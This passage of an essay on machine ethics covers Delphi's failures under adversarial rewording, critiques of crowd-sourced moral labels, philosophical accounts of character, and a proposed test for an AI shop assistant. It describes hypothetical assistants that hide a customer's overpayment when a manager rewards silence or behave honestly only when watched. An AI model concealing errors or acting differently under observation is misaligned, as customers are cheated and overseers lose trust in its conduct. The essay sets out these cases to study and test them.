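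Newer datasets also cover the same questions in other languages. *JETHICS* (2025) is a Japanese dataset with categories like those of ETHICS and 19,920 examples about virtue. It too excludes examples on which the evaluators disagreed. Such datasets can show whether a network has learned only one country's customs, but they still test only how it classifies a described person.

### When the wording changes

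Delphi's public website attracted millions of queries, and some of the answers were embarrassing. Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality* reports that Delphi labeled spending $15 on Christmas presents for one's children reasonable, $15,000 or $15 million okay, and $15 billion wasteful. Visitors also got it to produce racist, sexist and pro-genocide statements. Nautilus' *AI Is Already Making Moral Choices for Us. Now What?* reports that Delphi labeled becoming a robot bad but becoming a cyborg acceptable.

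Delphi could do this despite its 92.8% accuracy because both the formula for m and an accuracy score on held-out examples assume that new cases come from the same source as the training cases. Many visitors to the website were looking for mistakes rather than drawing random examples from the Norm Bank, and nobody had trained Delphi on questions about genocide that creates jobs. A virtue is supposed to hold up even when somebody is trying to talk you out of it.

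Jiang and colleagues tested the effect of wording more systematically. They combined 38 human rights with 213 groups of people to make about 8,000 statements, such as "poor people have the right to own property". Delphi failed to affirm the right in 1.3% of cases. The errors were most common for poor and homeless people and for people from certain countries. When the statements said that people "should have" the right, the failures fell to 0.2%. The rewording also changes the meaning, because someone could deny that poor people have a right in practice and still think they should have it. Similar flaws had appeared in 2020, when a network that Hendrycks and colleagues trained to estimate well-being rated "My cup is half full" at 0.2 and "My cup is half empty" at −1.7, although both sentences describe the same cup.

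Jiang and colleagues tried two ways to correct Delphi. The first added crowdworkers' judgements on queries that Delphi had got wrong, mostly about social justice, and this lowered the failures on the rights test from 1.3% to 0.7%. The second combined Delphi with explicit rules. Given "mass genocide for the greater good", the combined system breaks the phrase into parts, gets a verdict on each, applies principles such as a rule against killing, and then looks for the set of verdicts with the fewest logical conflicts. Unlike the first method, which only adds carefully chosen data, the second changes the kind of system by adding a step that can overrule the learned verdict for a stated reason. Guarini thought his classifier lacked something similar, a separate process that works on principles.

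### Whose morality does it learn?

The best-known criticism of Delphi would apply even if it never made an odd mistake. In *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language*, Talat, Blix and colleagues (2022) call such models "unsafe at any accuracy". They argue, among other things, that the average moral opinion may simply be a common prejudice. Their example is discrimination against Roma people, which has majority support in some parts of Europe. When a crowd guesses the weight of an ox, the average can come very close, and anyone can check it on a scale, but there is no comparable way to check an average moral opinion.

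Suppose three workers judge a case independently and the majority supplies the label. If each worker has a 0.7 probability of being right, the label has a 0.784 probability of being right. If a shared prejudice lowers each worker's probability to 0.4, the label's probability falls to 0.352. Majority voting therefore makes labels less accurate than one worker's judgment when each worker is more likely to be wrong than right, and a network trained on more cases from the same crowd would only learn its prejudice more accurately.

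The annotators also came from a narrow group. Talat, Blix and colleagues, in *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021), an earlier version of their critique, doubted the claim that the data represented diverse moral views, since the known annotators were mostly white and North American. The 2025 paper on Delphi acknowledges that Delphi's training judgements came primarily from educated, white crowdworkers in the United States, and that Delphi wrongly accepted eating with the left hand in India as normal.

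Jiang and colleagues reply that Delphi is descriptive, meaning that it predicts the judgements certain people would make, which the researchers themselves do not necessarily endorse. They also accept that a model trained on a crowd's judgements can absorb the crowd's prejudices, so they want to correct it with explicit principles of justice. This is a form of reflective equilibrium, an idea they take from the philosopher John Rawls.

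Talat and colleagues answer that giving a moral verdict is itself prescriptive, whatever its makers intend. This seems too strong as a claim about prediction. A sociologist who writes that most people in a village condemn divorce has not condemned it herself. But Delphi outputs "it's wrong", when it could easily have been made to output "most of our workers would call this wrong". Their objection is also stronger once another program uses the verdict to decide what to do, because the workers' judgements then become a standard of conduct, and the workers have no say in how anyone applies it.

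### From judging to acting

People's actions often differ from their moral judgments. Talat and colleagues cite a 2016 study by Kathryn Francis and others in which people chose different solutions to moral dilemmas in virtual reality than they did when reading about them. A high score on written cases would therefore be weak evidence of good conduct even in a person.

Waldner and Miikkulainen's 2025 adventure game provides some evidence about a language model. GPT-4o both played the game and scored how ethical each action was, and by its own scores it chose less ethically as the danger rose. This suggests that a model can rate an action highly without choosing it, although the game set ethics against survival. A more direct measure would be how often GPT-4o rejected its highest-scored action when a safe alternative was also available.

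Delphi itself takes no actions, but researchers have connected it to programs that do. In one test, Jiang and colleagues had another model write possible sentences for a story and used Delphi to pick the most morally positive. Human readers scored the resulting stories 12.1% to 30.5% higher for prosocial content than those from the strongest alternatives. Delphi's judgements guided behaviour here only because an engineer had connected the two programs. The writing model was unchanged, so without Delphi it would write as before.

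Acting also weakens the statistical guarantee, because an agent's choices, unlike a classifier's, help determine which cases it meets next. An assistant that tells a customer a small lie may soon have to decide whether to forge a document to cover it. Training cases from people who seldom got into such trouble would include few decisions of that kind. Even without this effect, an agent that followed a judge with 92.8% accuracy through ten independent decisions would have less than an even chance of getting them all right.

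To measure the gap properly, researchers could present the same hundred situations in two forms. In one, the model judges what somebody else should do. In the other, it has a task to complete, and doing the right thing makes the task harder. These are invented results for two models:

| Result | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Judges correctly and acts rightly | 80 | 70 |
| Judges correctly but acts wrongly | 10 | 20 |
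| Misjudges and acts wrongly | 10 | 0 |
| Misjudges but acts rightly | 0 | 10 |

Both models judge 90 situations correctly and act rightly in 80, so separate tests of judgement and action would not distinguish them. Comparing each model's judgement with its action in the same situation does distinguish them. Half of A's wrong actions go with a wrong judgement, and more or better moral data might correct those. B judges correctly in all 20 situations where it acts wrongly, so training it on more verdicts would not help.

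## Is the result a character or a pattern classifier?

A model that judges a situation correctly and then acts wrongly lacks something. To say what it lacks, and whether any of the systems so far has it, we need a standard of character not chosen with a particular machine in mind. Aristotle offers one, and more recent philosophers offer others that require less in some ways and more in others.

### What counts as character?

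Aristotle's *Nicomachean Ethics* distinguishes doing a just act from acting as a just person would. To act as a just person would, someone must know what she is doing, choose the act for its own sake, and act from a firm and unchangeable state. A tourist who drops a coin that a beggar later finds has not been generous, because she did not know what she was doing. A shopkeeper who gives correct change for fear of exposure does not choose the act for its own sake. A man who gives to beggars only on sunny days lacks the firm state.

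Aristotle also says that a man who takes no pleasure in acting justly is not just. A temperate person's desires agree with reason, whereas a merely self-controlled person wants the third glass of wine and has to resist it.

The philosopher John Doris doubts that many people have such virtues, but he gives a useful account of what having one would imply for behaviour. According to Doris (1998), in *Persons, Situations, and Virtue Ethics*, someone who attributes a virtue to a person implies that:

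P(virtuous behaviour | a situation that calls for it) is markedly above chance

This leaves open what "chance" means. Suppose nine people in ten hand back a dropped wallet. A woman with a 90% probability of handing it back does far better than a coin toss, but she is only typical. We learn more about her from what she does in situations where most people do the wrong thing, and Doris thinks traits are especially poor at predicting what people do in those situations.

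Howard and Muntean adopted Julia Annas's comparison of virtue with practical skill. Annas also holds that a learner must understand her teachers' reasons and want to learn, a desire Annas calls the "drive to aspire" (Adams 2015). Annas expects the learner to give reasons for what she does and to improve as she meets challenges, "rather than coming out with predictable repetition" (quoted in MacIver 2021).

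Requiring reasons may be too strict a test for some people and too easy for some machines. A grandmother who has been kind for eighty years may only be able to say that it seemed the right thing to do, while a chatbot can write a page about kindness on request. Perhaps an explanation should count only if the reason it gives made a difference to the act. For example, if a clerk says she returned money because it belonged to the customer, her explanation would count only if she would also have returned it with the security camera off.

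The table applies these standards to the four kinds of system. H is the human actor in the lifeboat cases.

| Standard | Lifeboat networks | Guarini's networks | BridgeWorld agents | Large moral classifiers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knows what it is doing (Aristotle) | No. It labels what H did and does nothing in the boat itself | No. It labels what Jack and Jill did | Barely. It compares numbers and has no concept of a life at stake | No. It distinguishes many situations, but it is not an actor in any of them |
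| Chooses the act for its own sake (Aristotle) | No. It has no acts to choose from | No, for the same reason | No. It attempts a rescue whenever one number exceeds another | No. It returns a verdict to whoever asks |
| Acts from a firm state (Aristotle) | Unknown. Its weights stay fixed, but nobody has put them under pressure | Unknown, for the same reason | In part. A few corrections or one exemplar can change it | No. A change of wording can reverse a verdict |
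| Behaves virtuously well above chance (Doris) | Does not apply, because it has no conduct | Does not apply | Yes, in the few situations it can meet | Does not apply unless an engineer connects it to something that acts |
| Explains and improves (Annas) | No. People correct its data and retrain it | No. It gives no reasons, and Guarini has to retrain it | It improves by the measure of its goal but explains nothing | No. Delphi gave short verdicts, and its makers did the correcting |

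BridgeWorld's agents are the only ones with conduct to assess, and whether they meet Doris's condition depends on which situations we count as calling for courage. An islander with a courage of 0, the value that saves the most lives, attempts every rescue in calm water and none in rough water, where both swimmers would probably drown. It attempts half of all rescues overall, so its conduct looks random if every rescue calls for courage, but consistently brave if only those in calm water do.

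It is also easy to satisfy the condition without having a virtue. An islander whose honesty is slightly above 0 always tells the truth about food, and a vending machine always gives the right change. Doris accepts that a dispositional account needs more than the conditional itself, and for Aristotle the missing part is why the agent acts.

A firm character holds out against pressures such as fear, boredom or an offer of money. A trained network's weights are in one sense more permanent than any human habit, because they don't change unless somebody changes them, but fixed weights don't guarantee firm verdicts. Delphi's verdicts changed when visitors to its website applied pressure.

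### Judging someone else's act

In the lifeboat, H faces the choice and the network labels it afterwards. Aristotle argues that a good state of mind can exist without doing any good, as in someone who is asleep. He remarks that at the Olympic Games the crown goes to those who compete, not to the strongest and most beautiful people present. A sleeper can wake up and act, but the network has no output that would let anyone into a boat.

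The network's verdicts are not evidence of integrity, even if labelling is an act that a network can perform honestly or corruptly, as a judge can when giving verdicts. We learn that a judge is honest when somebody offers her money for a different verdict and she refuses. Nobody can bribe the network, because it has nothing to gain from any verdict.

A better defence of moral classifiers is the view that virtue is a way of seeing. Doris attributes this view to John McDowell, who describes virtue as a "reliable sensitivity" to what matters morally in one's surroundings. A kind host notices that a quiet guest is unhappy when everyone else thinks he is tired. A network that could pick out the unhappy guest would have learned part of what the host knows.

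It would be only a part, though, because McDowell also thinks that virtue leads to right conduct and that good character "silences" temptations to do otherwise, and a classifier has no temptations. Doris objects to separating perception from conduct even in people. He says it would be odd to praise a dead man's unfailing moral perceptions while admitting that he behaved only averagely. He also doubts that moral perception is as reliable as the view requires. In an experiment by Darley and Batson, people in a hurry were less likely to help someone in need, and some apparently failed to notice that he needed help.

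### Having an intention

In the lifeboat data, H's intention is only an input. This leaves out how an intention guides a person's choice of means and rules out plans that conflict with it. A sailor who means to rescue a swimmer, for example, will look for another rope if the first one breaks, refuse if a passenger asks him to row away, and stop once the swimmer is safe.

The intention column in the lifeboat data does none of this for the network. Changing the entry from "save people" to "gain from a bribe" may change the network's classification of H, but it does not make the network seek money.

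The islanders come closer to having a character, because an islander's courage is its own and affects what it does. But an islander does not plan. The model uses the islander's goal to correct its courage after a rescue attempt, but the goal does not lead it to look for a better way to reach the swimmer. If the first attempt were impossible, nothing in the model would lead the islander to ask a neighbour for help.

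This limitation comes from the designs and does not apply to all machines. A program that plans a driving route, for example, finds another road when the first is closed. But the program has no reason of its own for reaching its destination, and Aristotle's condition that the agent choose the act for its own sake concerns such reasons.

### What agreement can show

Howard and Muntean define robo-virtue by agreement among networks. Such agreement is some evidence that a procedure is reliable, at least if the networks do not share a bias. Whether it is also evidence of a good motive depends on how likely the same agreement would be without one. Bayes' rule makes this precise:

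odds of a good motive after the evidence = odds before × P(evidence | good motive) / P(evidence | no such motive)

Suppose that networks that cared about the passengers would agree with each other on 95% of cases, and that networks that only fitted the labels would too. Their agreement probably indicates that they are accurate, but the likelihood ratio is 0.95/0.95 = 1, so it doesn't change the odds that they care, however many cases we add.

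The same is true of people. If a hundred cashiers count change correctly on camera, we learn that they can count. One cashier who admits a mistake nobody would have found, and loses her bonus for it, gives us more evidence about her honesty than the hundred do about theirs. If honest people would admit such a mistake 80% of the time and people who only want approval would admit it 20% of the time, a single admission multiplies the odds that she is honest by four.

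### The functionalist reply

A functionalist can accept all these criticisms of the actual systems and still think that a machine could have a character. On this view, caring about honesty means noticing when a true statement would mislead, being moved by this even when misleading people would benefit the machine, and correcting the false impression afterwards. If a machine had states that did all this, denying that it had a real motive would, for the functionalist, be like denying that a quartz watch really keeps time.

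Gudmunsen defends such a view of intentions, holding that an artificial agent has them if its functional states allow others to interpret it suitably as having them. He thinks many artificial agents already qualify. He compares them with groups. We say that a company intends to close a factory without looking for the intention in any one employee's brain. An important difference, he notes, is that a company can respond to moral reasons because its members do, while a machine has no members to rely on.

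The functionalist can then ask how many people would meet the standard. The psychologists Isen and Levin left a dime in the coin return of some public phones in a shopping plaza and had someone drop papers in front of each caller. Of the 16 people who found a dime, 14 helped pick up the papers, compared with only one of the 25 who did not. In another experiment, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Moral Character* (2016), people heard a crash and a woman's cries from the next room. When alone, 70% tried to help, but only 7% did when sitting with a stranger who ignored the noise.

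In Stanley Milgram's experiments, an experimenter told people to give another person increasingly strong electric shocks, which were fake. In one standard version, 65% continued to the highest level, 450 volts. When Milgram asked other people how far they would go, nobody expected to go beyond 300 volts.

Doris concludes that people mostly have "local" traits, which each cover a narrow kind of situation. His deliberately awkward example is "dime-finding, dropped-paper" compassion. Romero (2025) summarises another of Doris's arguments, which starts from the finding that personality measures typically correlate with behaviour at 0.3 or less. A correlation of 0.3 accounts for only 9% (0.3²) of the variation in behaviour.

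If Doris is right, an islander that is honest only about food is more like us than it seems. The functionalist can then argue that if such local traits are enough for character, a machine that has them can have character too. If they are not enough, most people also lack character, and it would be unfair to exclude machines for failing a test that most people fail.

### How far does the human evidence go?

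The evidence is more mixed than these experiments suggest. Researchers have had trouble replicating the dime study, although other studies also found that people's moods affect whether they help. Philpot and colleagues examined 219 video recordings of aggression in public places and found that at least one bystander intervened in 90.9% of them. On average, 3.76 of about 16 bystanders intervened, so a victim could usually expect help even though most bystanders gave none.

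Small correlations can also hide a stable trait. Suppose the correlation between people's honesty in any two situations is only 0.2. If we average each person's honesty over n situations and compare it with her average over n others, the expected correlation is:

R = nr / (1 + (n − 1)r)

With r = 0.2 and n = 20, this gives 4/4.8, or about 0.83. Someone's character may be hard to see in one afternoon but obvious over ten years. This does not fully answer Doris, because people in a sinking boat need to know what the sailor will do now, not how he behaves on average.

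Many defenders of Aristotle accept that virtue is rare. Doris replies that virtue ethics loses much of its appeal if it describes almost nobody. It may lose some, but an ideal that few people reach can still show the rest of us how to improve. The philosopher Christian Miller has proposed that most people have "mixed" traits, which are broad but not good enough to be virtues or bad enough to be vices.

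The functionalist's appeal to Doris has a more basic weakness. Doris argues that human traits are narrow, but he doesn't claim that people lack motives, and he explicitly allows intention and motivation to count when we assess actions. On one of his readings of Milgram's experiments, the participants felt compassion, but a misguided sense of obligation was stronger. The psychologists Sabini and Silver likewise explain several classic results by people's fear of embarrassment. On these explanations, behaviour varies because several motives compete and a small change in the situation can determine which one people act on.

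The lifeboat network is narrow for a different reason. It responds only to the data in its columns, and its errors don't come from competing motives. A person who fails to help because she is afraid of looking foolish may feel ashamed and do better next time. So people with patchy characters still have conflicting motives and a capacity for shame, which the network lacks, though some future machine might have them too.

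### Does the machine have to feel anything?

Semler (2025) argues in *Moral Agency without Consciousness* that something can be a moral agent without being conscious. Some philosophers disagree, holding that a machine cannot be moral or immoral because it feels nothing. Semler defines a moral agent as a genuine source of moral action, roughly something that can act for moral reasons and be responsible for what it does. This requires action, having moral concepts, responding to moral reasons, and moral understanding, and she argues that none of these depends on conscious experience.

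Responding to moral reasons has three parts in Semler's account. Suppose Aleks can take a short way home that would injure a bystander or a longer way that would hurt nobody. He must notice that the injury matters morally, treat it as a reason against the short way, and be able to change his route because of it. People often do these things with strong feelings, but she thinks feelings are only one way to get the information and act on it. We can recognise a violation of someone's rights from a written description without feeling anything.

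Delphi can often do something like Aleks's first step, and arguably the second. It fails at the third because it has no way to change, a reason unrelated to consciousness.

Semler assesses moral understanding using six abilities listed by the philosopher Alison Hills. Someone who understands why an act is wrong can follow another person's explanation and give one in her own words. She can also draw the moral conclusion from the reasons and supply the reasons when told the conclusion, both in the original case and in similar ones. A lifeboat network can reach a verdict from the features of a case, and can do the same in similar cases if it generalises, so it has at best two of the six abilities.

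The strongest objection to Semler is that moral agency requires empathy, in the sense of sharing other people's feelings. Some philosophers infer this from psychopaths, who can often tell what others feel without feeling it themselves. Semler replies that psychopaths may be moral agents who behave badly, perhaps because they lack the motivation to do better. This reply defends her claim about agency, but it implies that a system could have all four capacities and still be cruel. Even a successful argument for artificial moral agents would therefore not establish that machines can be virtuous.

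Aristotle's remark about pleasure is harder to separate from consciousness. If a just person must enjoy acting justly, and enjoyment is a feeling, then a machine that feels nothing cannot be fully just. A functionalist could interpret the enjoyment as an absence of inner conflict, which a machine might have. But a machine with only one goal also has no inner conflict, and nobody would call a chess program temperate just because it has no appetites.

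### Where would a motive come from?

Guarini's classifiers had no motives, but he turned to motivation in *Conative Dimensions of Machine Ethics: A Defense of Duty* (2012). "Conative" means relating to desire and will.

Duty is an interesting candidate for a machine's motive because people can act from it without wanting to. A hospital robot might have the goals of saving its battery and finishing its round on time, but rank keeping its promises above both. If it had promised to visit a patient at the far end of the ward, it would go even though the trip made it late. Aristotle would compare this robot to a self-controlled person, because its other goals still favour staying away. Even so, none of the systems in the table has this arrangement of motives.

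One could object that the robot's sense of duty belongs to whoever programmed it. Gudmunsen thinks artificial agents usually have this problem, and fail to be moral agents because they do not both respond to moral reasons and act autonomously. His example is an imaginary Moral Decision Machine, which applies a database of human moral decisions to new situations, much as the lifeboat networks apply their labels. He thinks it responds to moral reasons as people do, but is not responsible for its answers because it always defers to somebody else's judgement. Similarly, a man who settled every moral question by asking his sister might give excellent answers if she were wise, but they would reflect her judgement rather than his.

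People also learn morality from others, so Gudmunsen needs to explain why children can become autonomous and most machines cannot. He argues that autonomy requires the right kind of history, in which the causal source of an agent's actions is not another agent. Parents influence a child but seldom determine what she will do in a crisis at forty, whereas a designer may have determined exactly what a machine will do. The line is not sharp, because some parents are very controlling and some designers cannot predict their own machines. Gudmunsen therefore thinks a designed agent could be autonomous. Its designer could leave what determines its actions to chance or evolution, and Gudmunsen considers evolution more promising.

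Gudmunsen has in mind artificial life, in which simple digital organisms evolve with as little interference as possible. This would give evolution a better role than finding networks that fit the labels more closely. Howard and Muntean's plan would not meet his condition if people's labels decided which networks reproduced. BridgeWorld has a similar difficulty, since Stenseke chose each society's goal.

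He divides the capacities behind human morality into biological, psychological and conceptual ones. He expects artificial organisms to evolve the biological ones readily, the psychological ones with more difficulty, and the conceptual ones with the most difficulty, since only one species on Earth has evolved them. A designer could add concepts by other means, but he admits that this might undermine the organism's autonomy.

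A designer who interferes less also has less control over whether the agent turns out good. The agent might be responsible for its actions and still steal, so autonomy is not enough for someone who wants an honest machine. Gudmunsen can accept this risk because he aims to explain how artificial moral agents could exist, and he would value them partly for offering a non-human view of morality.

### Would a virtuous person build one?

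Ryan Tonkens has asked whether machine ethics can satisfy the moral theories that researchers hope to build into machines. Gudmunsen reports that Tonkens argues that anyone who designs a Kantian moral agent will inevitably treat it as a means, which Kant's theory forbids. In *Out of Character* (2012), Tonkens raised a parallel question about virtuous machines and concluded that virtue ethics does not permit us to create them.

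The problem becomes more serious as machines come closer to having a real character. Using a lifeboat classifier does not wrong it, because it has no aims to frustrate. But suppose a company builds a sales assistant that is really honest, then orders it to hide a fault in the product. Either the company created a character in order to override it, or it expects the assistant to obey, in which case it did not want an honest assistant.

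This does not show that making such a machine must be wrong. Parents also have children for mixed reasons, including wanting help on the farm, and we do not criticise them for bringing up a kind child. A fair-minded maker might be one who lets the machine act on its honesty even when that is inconvenient for her. Her willingness would be good evidence about her own character, and giving the machine such opportunities is also the best way to learn about its character.

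### A test that could tell them apart

Imagine an artificial shop assistant that takes payments and has a weekly sales target. In its training, customers sometimes paid twice by mistake, and it learned to tell them. The tester wants to know whether this is honesty, a way of getting approval, or a response to familiar words. She can change four things:

- **The situation.** The assistant discovers that yesterday it gave a customer the wrong weight limit for a ladder, and nobody has noticed.
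- **The wording.** The records describe the double payment as an "unreconciled duplicate transaction", or a customer mentions it in a rambling message about her holiday.
- **The cost.** If the assistant tells the customer, it will miss its target.
- **The incentives.** The manager praises assistants that keep quiet, and nobody else will read the records.

These invented figures give the percentage of trials in which each kind of assistant would tell the customer:

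| Change | Honest assistant | Approval-seeking assistant | Word-matching assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95 | 95 | 95 |
| New situation | 88 | 85 | 40 |
| New wording | 94 | 94 | 50 |
| Telling costs it the target | 85 | 80 | 95 |
| Manager rewards silence | 82 | 10 | 95 |

A tester needs to change the situation, the wording, the cost and the incentives. If she changed only the cost and the incentives, the word-matching assistant would get the highest marks, because it ignores both. She could barely distinguish honesty from a desire for approval by changing only the situation and the wording. It would be sensible to combine some of the changes, for instance by using new wording when the manager rewards silence.

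Bayes' rule shows which trials are most informative. In the familiar case, telling the customer does not change the odds of honesty over approval-seeking. When the manager rewards silence, telling the customer multiplies those odds by 8.2 (82/10).

The tester also has to make sure that her situations call for honesty. *Situationism and trait-eliciting situations* (2022) argues that some of the experiments Doris relies on did not call for the trait in question, because stress, unfamiliarity or ambiguity made it harder for people to recognise and respond to reasons. Similarly, if an assistant cannot understand the rambling message, its failure is in reading and isn't evidence of dishonesty. To check for this, the tester could ask a separate copy of the assistant whether the customer paid twice, and leave out the trials where it answers wrongly.

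Human shop assistants should take the same test. We often judge people by their intentions, but it is unclear what the equivalent would be in a machine, so it is fairest to compare patterns of conduct. The human results would also give "chance" a definite meaning. If 60% of human assistants told the customer when their manager rewarded silence, a machine that did so 82% of the time would be unusually honest, although it would still keep quiet nearly a fifth of the time.

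The tester should switch off learning during these trials, because the assistant might otherwise adapt to the test. She can measure firmness separately by switching learning back on and timing how long the behaviour survives bad incentives. For example, a BridgeWorld agent with a generosity of 0.8 will stop giving food after eight corrections of 0.1 if its neighbours start to blame it for sharing. Aristotle thought that the same kind of practice that produces virtues can also destroy them, so the change itself would not surprise him. But eight corrections is very few for something we might call a firm state.

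Another useful test would let the assistant choose its work. Doris advises a married person tempted by a colleague to decline a candlelit dinner rather than go and rely on character to resist. Similarly, an assistant that sometimes gives in to pressure might ask not to work for a manager who rewards silence. Most tests would miss this kind of self-knowledge because the tester decides which situations the agent will face.

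Tests of the lifeboat networks, Guarini's networks and Delphi could cover only new situations and new wording, and could examine these systems only as judges, because no choice can leave them worse off. Tests of the islanders could also include losses and changed incentives, but their world has no wording to vary and only three kinds of dilemma.

A shopkeeper who believes that God punishes every theft would pass every part of this test, because no tester can make her believe she is unobserved. Researchers may be able to go further with a machine if they can find the internal state that represents being watched and switch it off without changing anything else. If the assistant then starts keeping the money, it was acting out of fear of detection. They would also need to switch off an unrelated state in another copy, because damage to the network could by itself make the assistant keep the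 money.
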